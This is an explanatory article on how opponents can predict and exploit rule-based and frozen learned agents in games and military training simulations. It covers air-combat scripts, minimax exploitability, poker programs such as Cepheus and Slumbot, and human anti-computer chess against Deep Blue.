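# How predictable rule-based AI agents are to human opponents in games and military simulation

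## What rule-based agents are and what makes them predictable

A rule-based agent is a computer-controlled player, vehicle or military unit whose behaviour people have written in advance as explicit conditions and responses. Video games use such agents as opponents, and armed forces use them in training as simulated friendly and enemy forces. Because the rules are written before play begins, a human opponent who learns them may be able to predict the agent's moves, provoke it into a bad one, or do something the designers didn't plan for. How useful this knowledge is depends on how the agent works and whether it can change during play.

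A policy is the complete mapping from what an agent observes to what it does, whether a person wrote it or a machine learned it. A frozen policy stays the same while someone plays against it, but it can still react, just as a thermostat reacts to temperature without changing its rule.

### From if-then rules to production systems

Military simulators call their software-controlled units computer-generated forces. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes how developers traditionally program these units' behaviour. They question subject experts, turn the answers into a conceptual model, and write the model as a script. Knowledge can be lost at each step, so the finished rules may cover less than the expert knew.

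The simplest script is a list of if-then rules, whose conditions can be matters of degree. Gorton and colleagues give the example of a fuzzy rule, "if enemy in pursuit and close, perform jink", where a jink is a sudden evasive turn. The program rates each condition between 0 and 1 and compares the lower rating with a threshold. If pursuit rates 0.9, closeness rates 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the aircraft does not jink. There is still a boundary between jinking and not jinking, and an opponent can look for it.

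A finite-state machine groups rules by what the agent is currently doing. The agent is in one state at a time, and each state has its own behaviour and rules for leaving it. *More than the sum of its parts* (Gerretsen, Toubman and Dominicus) describes one for a simulated fighter that comes under attack while attacking. The fighter starts in the Engage state. When a missile seems to be approaching, the program checks whether the fighter is still guiding a missile of its own and, if so, estimates that missile's chance of success. The fighter keeps guiding its missile if the chance is good. If the chance is poor, it abandons the missile, evades the incoming one and returns to Engage. The machine is hierarchical, so Engage contains a layer of more specific behaviour.

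Game programmers ran into the limits of finite state machines early and developed behaviour trees in response, according to *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022). *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) explains that a state machine needs many transitions between states if it must respond to interruptions at any moment, and anyone who adds or removes a state has to revise those transitions. A behaviour tree avoids this by starting again from its root at every short interval, or tick. Each branch returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node works through its branches until one fails, and a fallback node tries them until one succeeds. The tree can therefore break off an action as soon as something more urgent comes up.

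Behaviour trees are easier to maintain than finite state machines, but they are not inherently harder to predict. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) treats the two as able to create the same overall behaviour. Both remain in use, and *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) lists current robotics software of each kind.

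Production systems organise much larger bodies of rules. In Soar, a well-known example, a working memory holds facts about the present situation. *Score* (2023) describes a cycle in which every rule that matches those facts fires at once, adding information and proposing operators, which are candidate actions. Soar then chooses one operator and applies it. If the rules leave a tie or no candidate, Soar treats this as an impasse and opens a sub-problem, which includes a description of why the impasse arose (*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, 2022). Soar can compile the solution into a new rule (*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, 2026), so the rules of this type of agent may change over time.

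Rule-based agents can be large. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes TacAir-Soar, a rule-based system that can fly most of the missions the US military gives to fixed-wing aircraft. In a 1997 exercise, it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break.

### A scripted dogfighter and its three weaknesses

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a much smaller agent, BUD FSM, as a practice opponent for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a series of simulated air-combat contests in 2019 and 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) ranks it third from the bottom of four agents. Zombie, the lowest, flies straight and level at a fixed speed. Rosie makes small changes of height and speed on a timer. BUD FSM recognises the state of the engagement and gives a scripted response, roughly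 as a novice pilot might. AlphaMav0, at the top, learned by playing against versions of itself.

In a scripted agent like BUD FSM, a small state machine selects a strategy and a lower layer converts it into a desired speed, heading and altitude. As an example, DeMay and colleagues describe how such an agent could select a "flare" when it detects an opponent closing from behind, slowing sharply so that the pursuer overshoots. This is a sound tactic against a pursuer who does not expect it, because the overshoot leaves the pursuer in front. The manoeuvres in the next three paragraphs are hypothetical, but each follows from the flare rule.

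A pilot who knows the flare is coming can approach with less excess speed or slightly to one side, brake when the agent brakes, and stay behind it. The agent behaves as it would have anyway, so the pilot's advantage comes only from predicting the flare.

The pilot can also trigger the flare on purpose. A fast pass from behind, with no plan to shoot, makes the agent lose speed that it will need for its next turn. The pilot then climbs away and comes back down on a slow target. Similarly, an opponent might make the fighter in Gerretsen and colleagues' diagram give up a doubtful shot by firing a missile that has little chance of hitting.

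The pilot may also do something that no rule describes. For example, the state machine may have entries for an opponent behind and an opponent ahead, but none for one circling directly below. The agent falls back on a default or treats the situation as the nearest one it has an entry for. This is a blind spot, a class of situations that an agent's rules, search or training either evaluate incorrectly or do not cover.

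These weaknesses can occur separately, as the laboratory's lower-level agents show. An opponent can predict where Zombie will be in ten seconds but cannot lure it, because it does not respond to opponents. Similarly, an opponent with a stopwatch can predict Rosie's changes but cannot provoke them. Conversely, an agent that chose at random between braking and turning hard whenever someone closed from behind would be hard to predict, but the pursuer could still force it to break off an attack. A beginner who has learned none of the agent's rules can also enter a blind spot by accident, in which case neither side may be able to predict what the agent will do next.

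Predictable responses and gaps in the rules also need different fixes. Randomising an agent's responses, which game theorists analyse as a mixed strategy, makes them harder to predict but doesn't help in situations the rules don't cover. Adding a rule may cover such a situation, but it also gives opponents another response they can trigger.

In practice the three often occur together. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to evade pursuit and tested it against a scripted pursuer that only turned and flew towards its target. The evader dashed into the blind spot behind the pursuer and slowed down, which prompted the pursuer to turn. Once the turn began, the evader circled, relying on the turn's consistent delay to stay out of view. It learned this tactic by trial and error in training, without a person devising it, and the script had no way to counter it.

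### Search programs and learned agents

A search program, such as a conventional chess engine, calculates its moves rather than storing a response for each situation. It generates possible moves and replies to some depth and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula for how good a position is. Monte Carlo tree search, which Gorton and colleagues describe, instead estimates the value of moves by building a tree from simulated continuations. An opponent who knows a search program's design must still do much the same calculation to predict its next move. But knowing what the program's evaluation favors and roughly how deep it searches helps the opponent narrow down the positions it is likely to misjudge. Its errors tend to involve events beyond the end of the search or a term that the formula weights wrongly.

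Learned agents get their policies from data or from trial and error. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes PHANG-MAN, an agent that a Lockheed Martin team built for the trials. Three neural networks, each with a hidden layer of 12,288 units, learned different styles of fighting through rewards, and a fourth selects which of them flies the aircraft ten times a second. PHANG-MAN has no explicit rule such as "if the opponent closes from behind, brake". The fourth network used the three styles in different proportions against a randomly manoeuvring opponent and against a copy of itself. A fixed mapping produces this effect when it receives different inputs, although it can look like adaptation during play.

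Such an agent has no rules for an opponent to read, but as long as its policy stays frozen, what worked in one position will tend to work again when the position recurs. An opponent with enough games can find out by experiment what works. Even a policy that randomises has stable probabilities, which an observer can estimate. The Johns Hopkins laboratory used this stability to train its own agents. Its system stored frozen past versions, and each new version played against them until it reached a set win ratio and joined the store. Tang and colleagues did something similar with drones, and their last pursuer kept every archived evader in view at a rate above 0.82.

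That figure shows that learned policies can be beaten once frozen, but the pursuer may have scored well by becoming better at flying rather than by finding a particular fault in each policy. An adversarial policy makes a cleaner test for such faults because it is trained to beat one particular agent, not to play well in general.

Training also leaves blind spots. When Tang and colleagues focused training on the most difficult learned opponents, the agents became slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted ones. A simple opponent, like an ingenious one, may fall outside what an agent has practised against.

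### Three ways of knowing a design

"Knowing how the agent works" can mean reading its code, knowing the principles behind it, or having watched it play many times.

A scripted agent's code is the fullest source of information about how it will behave. It contains the exact thresholds, and a patient reader can look for situations the rules don't cover without playing a game. The behaviour can still be hard to predict from the code. Iovino and colleagues describe a robot whose behaviour tree checks whether it has reached the delivery point before it checks whether it is holding the cube it must deliver. The robot drives to the delivery point, then sets off to fetch the cube. Leaving makes the first condition fail, so the tree sends it back, and it shuttles back and forth indefinitely. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but they are in the wrong order. A reader can learn almost nothing from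 the numbers in a learned agent's network, but anyone who has a copy of the agent can run it in private as often as they like.

Knowledge of the principles behind an agent is less detailed and easier to get. The Johns Hopkins team based the rules of its simpler reactive agents on basic fighter manoeuvres, which pilots must master before they move on to more complicated missions. A pilot who knew only this could roughly predict the agents' responses, but not the distances at which they start. Knowing the principles also helps against learned agents. One of PHANG-MAN's three networks earned larger rewards for shots at close range, and Pope and colleagues observe that its style could leave it open to counter-manoeuvres. A rival who knew about the reward might have guessed this weakness without seeing the network fly.

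Players can learn to predict a rule-based agent through repeated play, without access to its design. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) says that the fixed transitions of state machines and behaviour trees let a player who has met a type of character before "reliably anticipate and exploit it", though it offers this as background, not as a result. In *Reinforcement Learning Agent for a 2D Shooter Game* (2025), learned agents won between 76 and 96 per cent of games against two rule-based opponents. Games against one of them lasted only 73 to 118 steps, which the paper attributes to efficient exploitation of predictable patterns, while opponents that acted at random were harder to exploit. This explanation is plausible, but the learned agents had begun their training on demonstrations from that same rule-based opponent, which gave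 them unusual exposure to its behaviour. The games may also have been short simply because the opponent was weak.

The AlphaDogfight teams could also train against the laboratory's agents, which they received before the first event. Pope and colleagues tracked their agent's progress against BUD FSM over a training run of tens of thousands of engagements with many opponents. They also practised against agents meant to mimic those of rival teams. A human player gets far fewer games and sees only the situations that happen to come up. Agents with memory are harder to predict. Iovino and colleagues note that state machines can act on past decisions, which behaviour trees do not encode in their structure. A state machine may therefore respond differently to situations that look the same from outside.

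### Predictable to the operator, predictable to the adversary

The people who run an agent usually want to know what it will do. Iovino and colleagues say that policies for industrial robots must be readable so that staff can monitor and debug them and people nearby can understand what the robot is about to do. Pope and colleagues report that autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems still used only deterministic, rule-based methods, which they attribute to a lack of trust in the alternatives. Military trainers often want an exercise they can repeat. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) reports that learned agents had yet to surpass human or hard-coded ones in the more complex combat simulations that support wargaming, which gives trainers another reason to keep scripts.

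The same regularity is a weakness when a human opponent can learn it. Gorton and colleagues write that pilots in today's simulators fight computer-generated forces that act predictably, and that instructors must control many aspects of those forces by hand to give the pilots the training they need.

An agent's predictability to its operator can be at least partly separated from its predictability to an opponent. An operator may need a guarantee only about limits, for example that an aircraft will never descend below a certain height, and the agent can vary its choices within those limits. The reverse is also possible, and worse. A frozen neural network may baffle its operator while an opponent who has played it a thousand times anticipates it well. Pope and colleagues had a mild form of the operator's problem when identical scenarios sometimes ended in a win on one type of graphics processor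 and a loss on another. They suspected that rounding differences of about one part in a million were compounding fifty times per simulated second, and they cut off the surplus decimals to make the results consistent. Such small variations make a fight hard to reproduce exactly, but they offer little protection against an opponent who exploits one of the agent's broad habits, such as braking whenever someone approaches from behind.

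Operators also have information that adversaries lack. Smart Bandits, the software in which Gerretsen and colleagues build their state machines, highlights each simulated aircraft's current state during a run, and an instructor can change the conditions for leaving that state while the pilots are still flying. A scripted opponent may then surprise a pilot who learned the old conditions in an earlier run, although the instructor made the change.

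## What game theory says about an opponent who knows your rules

Game theorists can calculate how much an opponent gains from knowing an agent's policy, at least in simple games. Their clearest results are for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Two-player poker is zero-sum, and so is chess if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

### Guarding two gates

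Suppose a guard can cover one of two gates each day, and an attacker chooses a gate without seeing where the guard is. The attacker gains 3 by attacking gate A when it is uncovered, 1 by attacking gate B when it is uncovered, and nothing by attacking the covered gate. The guard loses whatever the attacker gains.

| | Attacker goes to A | Attacker goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard covers A | 0 | 1 |
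| Guard covers B | 3 | 0 |

If the guard always covers A, an attacker who knows this goes to B every day and gains 1. Always covering B is worse, because the attacker then gains 3 at A. In both cases the attacker plays a best response, the play that gains the most against a known policy. Let G(π, σ) be the attacker's average gain when the guard follows policy π and the attacker follows policy σ. A best response to π is any σ that maximizes G(π, σ). Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* that at least one best response involves no randomness. An attacker who knows the guard's policy can therefore go to whichever gate gives the higher average gain.

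The guard does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. If the guard covers gate A with probability p and gate B otherwise, an attack on A gains 3(1 − p) on average and an attack on B gains p. Both equal 0.75 when p is 3/4. At any other p, one of the attacks gains more than that. For example, an attack on A gains 1.2 at p = 0.6, and an attack on B gains 0.9 at p = 0.9. An attacker who knows that the guard uses p = 3/4 still gains an average of 0.75 at either gate.

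The attacker can do the same calculation. If the attacker goes to A with probability q, the average gain is 1 − q when the guard covers A and 3q when the guard covers B. The two are equal when q is 1/4, which makes the average gain 0.75 again. So the guard can keep the attacker's average gain from exceeding 0.75, and the attacker can guarantee an average of at least 0.75 whatever the guard does.

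John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two figures always match in a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of deterministic policies, provided that both sides may randomise. This is the minimax theorem:

min_π max_σ G(π, σ) = max_σ min_π G(π, σ) = v

On the left, the guard picks a policy first and the attacker responds. In the middle, the attacker commits first and the guard responds. Both equal v, the minimax value of the game. Without randomness, the order matters in the gate game because a guard who commits first loses 1, whereas an attacker who commits first gains nothing. With optimal mixed strategies, the order makes no difference, so either player could publish their probabilities without losing anything. Some games with infinitely many options have no such value.

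Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this:

e(π) = max_σ G(π, σ) − v

Always covering A has an exploitability of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and always covering B has an exploitability of 2.25. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use the same measure but average it over both roles, since an agent that plays both sides of a game may be weak in only one. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses the best-response term alone, as the most that a player with full knowledge of a policy can win against it, and reports how close a real player comes to that maximum.

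### Knowing the draw, and adapting by a known rule

The theorem protects a guard whose probabilities are known, as long as the attacker doesn't also know the guard's choice for the day. If the attacker learns each morning where the guard will stand, the attacker gains 1 at B on three days in four and 3 at A on the other, an average of 1.5 per day. A guard who can't keep the daily choice secret does better to stand at A every day, which concedes only 1. The same problem arises in software that draws its random numbers from a formula, because an opponent who has the code and the formula's starting number can compute every draw in advance.

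The guarantee also holds only on average. On a day when the guard is at B and the attacker goes to A, the guard loses the full 3. Such losses even out over thousands of poker hands, but a commander who fights one battle may care more about the worst outcome than the average.

A guard might instead adapt by covering whichever gate the attacker chose last. This stops an attacker who keeps returning to the same gate. But an attacker who knows the rule can alternate, gaining 3 at A while the guard is at B, then 1 at B after the guard has moved to A. The attacker gains an average of 2 per attack, twice what the guard would lose by always staying at A. Like the scripted fighter that brakes whenever someone closes from behind, this guard follows a fixed rule that the opponent can use to steer it.

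A more elaborate rule would have the same problem if it were deterministic. An attacker who knew the rule and the record of past attacks could work out which gate was open each day, and an open gate is worth at least 1. Adapting can still help against an attacker who doesn't know the rule or can't follow it.

The drawback of optimal play is that it does not exploit mistakes. If an attacker goes to A every day out of habit, a guard who covers A with probability 3/4 still concedes 0.75, while a guard who noticed the habit would concede nothing. Timbers and colleagues measured this in Leduc poker, a research game with six cards, where a near-optimal program won only 30 per cent of what a best response would have won against a weak learned agent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) compares ways of winning more from such opponents while limiting the risk.

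### A gate missing from the model

Now suppose there is a third gate, C, worth 2 to the attacker, which the guard's planners left out. The guard still covers A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. An attacker who finds C goes there every day and gains 2. Changing the probabilities for A and B doesn't help, because the guard would still never cover C.

In the game with three gates, the best policy is to cover A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, and to leave B open because it is worth only 1. An attack on A or C then gains 1.2 on average, which is the real minimax value. The planners' policy had an exploitability of zero in their model but has an exploitability of 0.8 in the real game. They calculated correctly, but their model didn't match the real game. An attacker can exploit the policy without knowing the guard's probabilities, just by discovering that nobody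 ever guards C.

Assigning the wrong values to the gates causes a similar but smaller loss. If B is really worth 2 and there is no gate C, an attacker who chooses B gains 1.5 on average against the 3/4 policy, when the guard could have limited the attacker to 1.2.

The number of opponents matters too. If two attackers arrive together and take one gate each, the 3/4 policy loses 1.5 a day on average, while always covering A loses only 1. Methods for finding optimal strategies also lose their theoretical guarantees outside the two-player case. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025), a study of poker agents that includes hands with several players, acknowledges that its algorithms are guaranteed to converge only in ideal two-player zero-sum games.

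An attacker with unexpected motives is less of a problem. The guard's limit of 0.75 applies to any choice between A and B, whatever the attacker's purpose. The limit does depend on the guard having the right list of gates and the right estimate of the damage from losing each one.

### Why a chess program does not need to randomise

The guard in these examples has to randomise because they must choose a gate before seeing the attack. If the guard could see the attacker coming and still reach either gate in time, they could follow the rule "cover the gate under attack", and the attacker would gain nothing from knowing it.

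Chess is closer to this second version. It is a game of perfect information, in which both players see everything that has happened and move in turn. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) notes that Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that finite two-player zero-sum games of this kind are solvable. The solution works backwards from the end, starting by marking every finished position as a win, a draw or a loss for the player whose turn it would be. A position one move earlier is a win if any move from it leaves the opponent in a lost position, a draw if the best available move leads to a draw, and a loss otherwise. Repeating this back to the opening position gives the value of the game and, in every position, at least one move that preserves that position's value. A policy that always plays such a move can be completely deterministic, and an opponent with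 a printed copy of it still can't get more than the value of the game.

Researchers have solved Connect Four and checkers, but chess is far too large to solve. A chess program therefore relies on its evaluation function. If the program is deterministic, an opponent who finds one winning sequence can win with it again under the same conditions.

Exploitability is not very informative about such programs. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest measuring how hard the winning line is to find. To test this, they trained a program to beat frozen copies of an agent modelled on AlphaZero, which combines a learned neural network with tree search. In chess, their program learned to beat a copy trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not copies trained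 on 100,000 or more. They suspect that it never won a first game against the later copies and so had nothing to learn from, which makes its failure weak evidence that those copies were sound. The finished agent was also not especially strong, since it could beat the chess program Stockfish only up to level 5.

### Limit hold'em, where the strategy is public

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, so a deterministic policy reveals information about the player's hand. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, found, for example, that when an opponent opened the betting with a raise, the general language model GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others it played. The opponent could therefore infer roughly what it held from a second raise. Provost and colleagues think language models are probably very exploitable for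 this reason, but they did not measure this.

A good poker player raises with some weak hands and sometimes only calls with strong ones. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones, with a round of betting before the first public cards appear and after each set. "Heads-up" means two players, and "limit" means all bets have a fixed size. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced that they had essentially solved this version. Their 2017 article is an extended version with results from matches.

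A program computed the strategy, called Cepheus, by playing against itself. At each decision, it kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than the one it took, and it chose actions with larger totals more often. The game has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and the program made 1,579 passes through all of them, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers. Cepheus is a mixed strategy, meaning that it chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, and a frozen policy, meaning that those probabilities no longer change.

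Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Professionals regard 50 of these units as a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand in the no-limit game loses 750. Since players take turns as dealer, neither has an advantage over a whole match, so the minimax value is zero. A strategy's exploitability is then what a best response would win from it.

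Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues chose their threshold of one thousandth by imagining someone who plays the best response without error for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so a player with an average advantage of 1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000, or about one thousandth of a big blind per hand, would still have a one-in-twenty chance of being behind after 70 years.

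Visitors to a public website could play against Cepheus and inspect its strategy. Over two years, people using 39,564 usernames played about 3.6 million hands, and Cepheus won an average of 169.9 units per hand. Many were probably weak players, and most never finished a 100-hand match. Bowling and colleagues therefore took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, to avoid mistaking luck for skill. On the second half, the top fifth still lost 87 units per hand. This fits the theorem, though the article does not report how many of these players studied the strategy or whether any were professionals. The exploitability calculation is stronger evidence because it covers every possible opponent.

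The same calculation revealed large faults in earlier programs that matches had not. The table gives the exploitability of some of the University of Alberta's programs and their losses to Cepheus, both in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
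| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than Polaris 2008 did, although a best response could win almost twice as much from Hyperborean. Cepheus plays the same way against everyone and doesn't look for weaknesses, so it rarely exploits the worst ones. Human players may miss them too. Polaris narrowly won a championship match against human players in 2008 with a strategy that a best response could beat by 235 units, almost five times the margin a professional hopes for.

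### No-limit hold'em and the bets that programs left out

In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any number of chips, and the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for anyone to compute an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a test called local best response, which needs less computation. The test has full access to the probabilities in a program's strategy and plays real hands against that program.

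The test begins by treating every possible pair of private cards as equally likely. After each action by the program, it updates these chances with Bayes' rule: if the program would raise often with one pair and seldom with another, a raise makes the first pair more likely. It then picks the action with the highest expected value, on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards. Let P be the chips in the pot, c the amount needed to call, a the additional bet, f the chance that the program folds and w the chance of winning if it stays in. The bet is worth

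f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)]

For example, the pot might be 10 chips, with nothing to call. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold half the time and wins 40 per cent of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10) = 6 chips. Local best response looks only one action ahead, so a true best response would win at least as much. The winnings of local best response are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

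Lisý and Bowling first tried local best response on simple rule-based agents, including one that calls every bet whatever its cards. The best response to that agent is to wait until all the public cards are out and then bet everything whenever a win is more likely than not. That is the case in half of the hands, and the bet wins three times out of four. With 200 big blinds at stake, the average gain is 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet from the start and 49 when it had to wait until the third round. A competent player who noticed that the agent never folds could win much of this amount without a computer.

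They then tested four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. The developers had computed fixed mixed strategies for a simplified game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. All four programs could be beaten for more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Local best response won between 0.407 and 1.048 big blinds per hand from them even when it could only fold or call. In the competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand had separated the top three programs. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four but had lost to Slumbot, another of them, in direct play.

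Most of the losses came from grouping the cards, which made the programs treat hands that called for different play as if they were the same. Against Slumbot, for example, local best response won 4,020 units using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. The simplified games almost always include these actions, so unfamiliar bets were not the main problem.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every possible hand but whose strategy covered only those same four options. It is the closest real counterpart to the guard who has never heard of gate C. As long as the opponent kept to the four options, even an exact best response could win only 90 units from the program, and local best response lost 536 to it. Once local best response could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403. The program handled an unfamiliar bet by treating it as the nearest one in its plan, so it responded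 with probabilities balanced for a different bet. Choosing at random between neighbouring bets instead reduced the loss only to 1,981. The opponent needed only a handful of bets from outside the plan to win 1,849.

These figures are for an opponent who can read the program's probabilities for each of its 1,326 possible hands, which no human player at the table can do. Human gains against programs of this type have been much smaller. In a 2015 match cited in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a team of professionals beat Claudico, another program that relied on a simplified game, by 91 units per hand. Local best response was not used in that match, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even experts gain only part of what they could with a complete description of a program's policy.

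### Later poker programs

DeepStack, the program that Moravčík and colleagues built, calculates action probabilities for the current situation each time it must act, instead of preparing a complete strategy beforehand. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of situations more than a few moves ahead. Because it calculates during play, it can use the actual size of an unusual bet. The same situation still leads to the same probabilities, so its policy is frozen in the sense used here.

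Moravčík and colleagues proved that the exploitability of this method is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the neural network's error, T is the number of rounds of calculation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants of the game. Better estimates and more computing time bring the strategy closer to optimal. To act at human speed, however, DeepStack considers only two or three bet sizes besides betting everything. The proof does not cover that shortcut, so the researchers had to test the playing version by experiment. Local best response lost more than 350 units per hand to it, and 33 professionals lost an average of 492 units per hand over 44,852 hands. Only 11 of the professionals finished the 3,000 hands the researchers had asked for, which limited the group's chances to learn DeepStack's habits.

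When local best response fails to beat an agent, the reason may also be that the test missed the agent's weaknesses. In a simplified no-limit game, Timbers and colleagues compared local best response with a best response learned through training and search. Against an opponent that acted at random, local best response won only 65 per cent of the possible amount, while the learned method won 99 per cent. Against an opponent that always called, local best response won 99 per cent and the learned method 69 per cent.

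Poker programs have continued to improve. *Student of Games* (2021) describes a program that combines search with learning and that beat the strongest openly available no-limit agent. Its developers proved that the method approaches perfect play as computing power and the capacity of its networks increase. GTO Wizard AI computes its strategy during play and does not adjust to particular opponents. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company that makes it, report that it beat Slumbot by 194 units per hand over 150,000 hands. That margin shows that Slumbot loses to a stronger player, but it does not directly measure how exploitable GTO Wizard AI is.

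Kubíček and colleagues' agent learned by playing against itself and chose its own bet sizes rather than picking from a preset list. After four days of training, the frozen agent was about level with a newer version of Slumbot, winning 13.5 units per hand with a margin of error of 36.7. Local best response scored −1,622.7 against the new agent but had scored 4,020 against the 2016 Slumbot. Two programs that draw with each other may therefore differ greatly in how much an informed opponent could win from them. But local best response gives only a lower bound on that amount, so the new agent may still have weaknesses that the test didn't find.

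## Matches between people and board-game programs

Nobody can compute perfect chess, so chess programs rely on estimates, and a person who understands those estimates may be able to predict where they will be wrong. Until about 2008, strong players tried to exploit these errors, an approach they called anti-computer chess. Their matches were not controlled experiments, but they show how experts fared when they used a rough knowledge of search programs to try to win.

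### How a classical program picks a move

A classical program starts with its opening book, a stored list of early positions with recommended moves. If the current position is on the list, the program plays the recommended move without calculating. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, had a book of only a few thousand positions. It also had an "extended book", which IBM's software compiled from 700,000 grandmaster games. The extended book scored each move on factors including how often and how recently strong players had chosen it, and with what results. A good score could raise the move's value in Deep Blue's calculations by up to half a pawn. If the score was unusually high, Deep Blue could play the move at once.

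When the opening book runs out, the program searches through moves and replies to a depth counted in half-moves (one move by one side) and scores the final positions with its evaluation function. A typical function counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as about 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and adds smaller amounts for factors such as king safety. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will choose its best move.

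Suppose the program can capture a pawn or make a quiet move. The opponent has two replies to the capture, which lead to scores of +1 and −2, and two replies to the quiet move, which lead to +0.3 and +0.5. The opponent would choose the replies that lead to −2 and +0.3, so the program plays the quiet move. If it examined the quiet move first, it can stop examining the capture as soon as it finds the −2 reply. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and it saves a lot of computation without changing which move the program chooses.

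A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra half-move multiplies the number of positions to search by about 35. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Without pruning, it could search six half-moves ahead in that time, but not seven, and pruning at best doubles the depth. Programs follow some forcing lines further, but Deep Blue could not search to the end of a slow plan that took each side ten moves.

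### Where the design left openings for people

The horizon effect is a search program's failure to account for consequences beyond its search depth. If a program searches 10 half-moves ahead and the opponent's plan takes 16 to succeed, the search does not reach the outcome. A short trap is unlikely to work against such a program because the search covers all of it.

The effect can also make a program give a high score to a line that only postpones a setback. *A Tricky Position For Chess Programs* works through an endgame in which White can give up the queen for a rook, then win Black's queen with a knight. This leaves White with a bishop and a knight against a bare king, an advantage of at least 6.5 pawns that would normally win. No check or capture is available at that point, so a search may stop there. But Black's king can then attack both pieces at once and take one, and White can't force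 a win with the other. White can also delay this by giving several checks first. Each check and its reply use up two half-moves, so even a deeper search may end before the king's attack. Most programs usually scored the position sensibly, but some scored it badly with particular settings for the table that stores their earlier results.

Closed positions, where the pawns block each other, also cause trouble for the evaluation function. Dana Mackenzie, a chess blogger, describes a 2004 game against Fritz 7, a commercial program he had set below full strength. He blundered and twice lost a rook for a lesser piece, but Fritz let him block the board by move 45. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Fritz shuffled its pieces, moved a pawn just before the limit, repeated this, and agreed to a draw on move 192. A newer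 version at full strength, given fifteen minutes, still put White 2.6 pawns ahead in one of the blocked positions. Mackenzie first wrote that any human could see within seconds that White had no way through, then added a postscript with several ways White might try. The position may not have been completely blocked, which illustrates his point that a programmer would struggle to decide when a blockade detector should switch on.

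Human players targeted the opening book because it contained human knowledge that the program could not work out for itself. An unusual early move could force the program to start calculating sooner, but it also took the player out of familiar positions and often into a slightly worse one.

Programs could also put too much weight on winning material. In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he recalls that he was drifting into trouble in one game until he tricked the machine into accepting a sacrifice it should have refused.

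### Kasparov and the wrong model of Deep Blue

Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. For the 1997 rematch, IBM doubled the machine's speed and added chess knowledge. Kasparov had no access to the new machine or its games, according to ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ* (2002). The rules also allowed IBM's team to change the program between games, so the program stayed the same only within a single game.

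Kasparov won the first game against Deep Blue. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich recount in *A new era* that he prepared for the second by choosing a variation of the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, that he expected Deep Blue's database to lack. The plan failed, and Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the opening book and the next eight automatically from the extended book. It reached a comfortable position without calculating any of these 17 moves. Kasparov could escape the extended book only by playing a line that grandmasters had rarely played, and he didn't do so until move 19.

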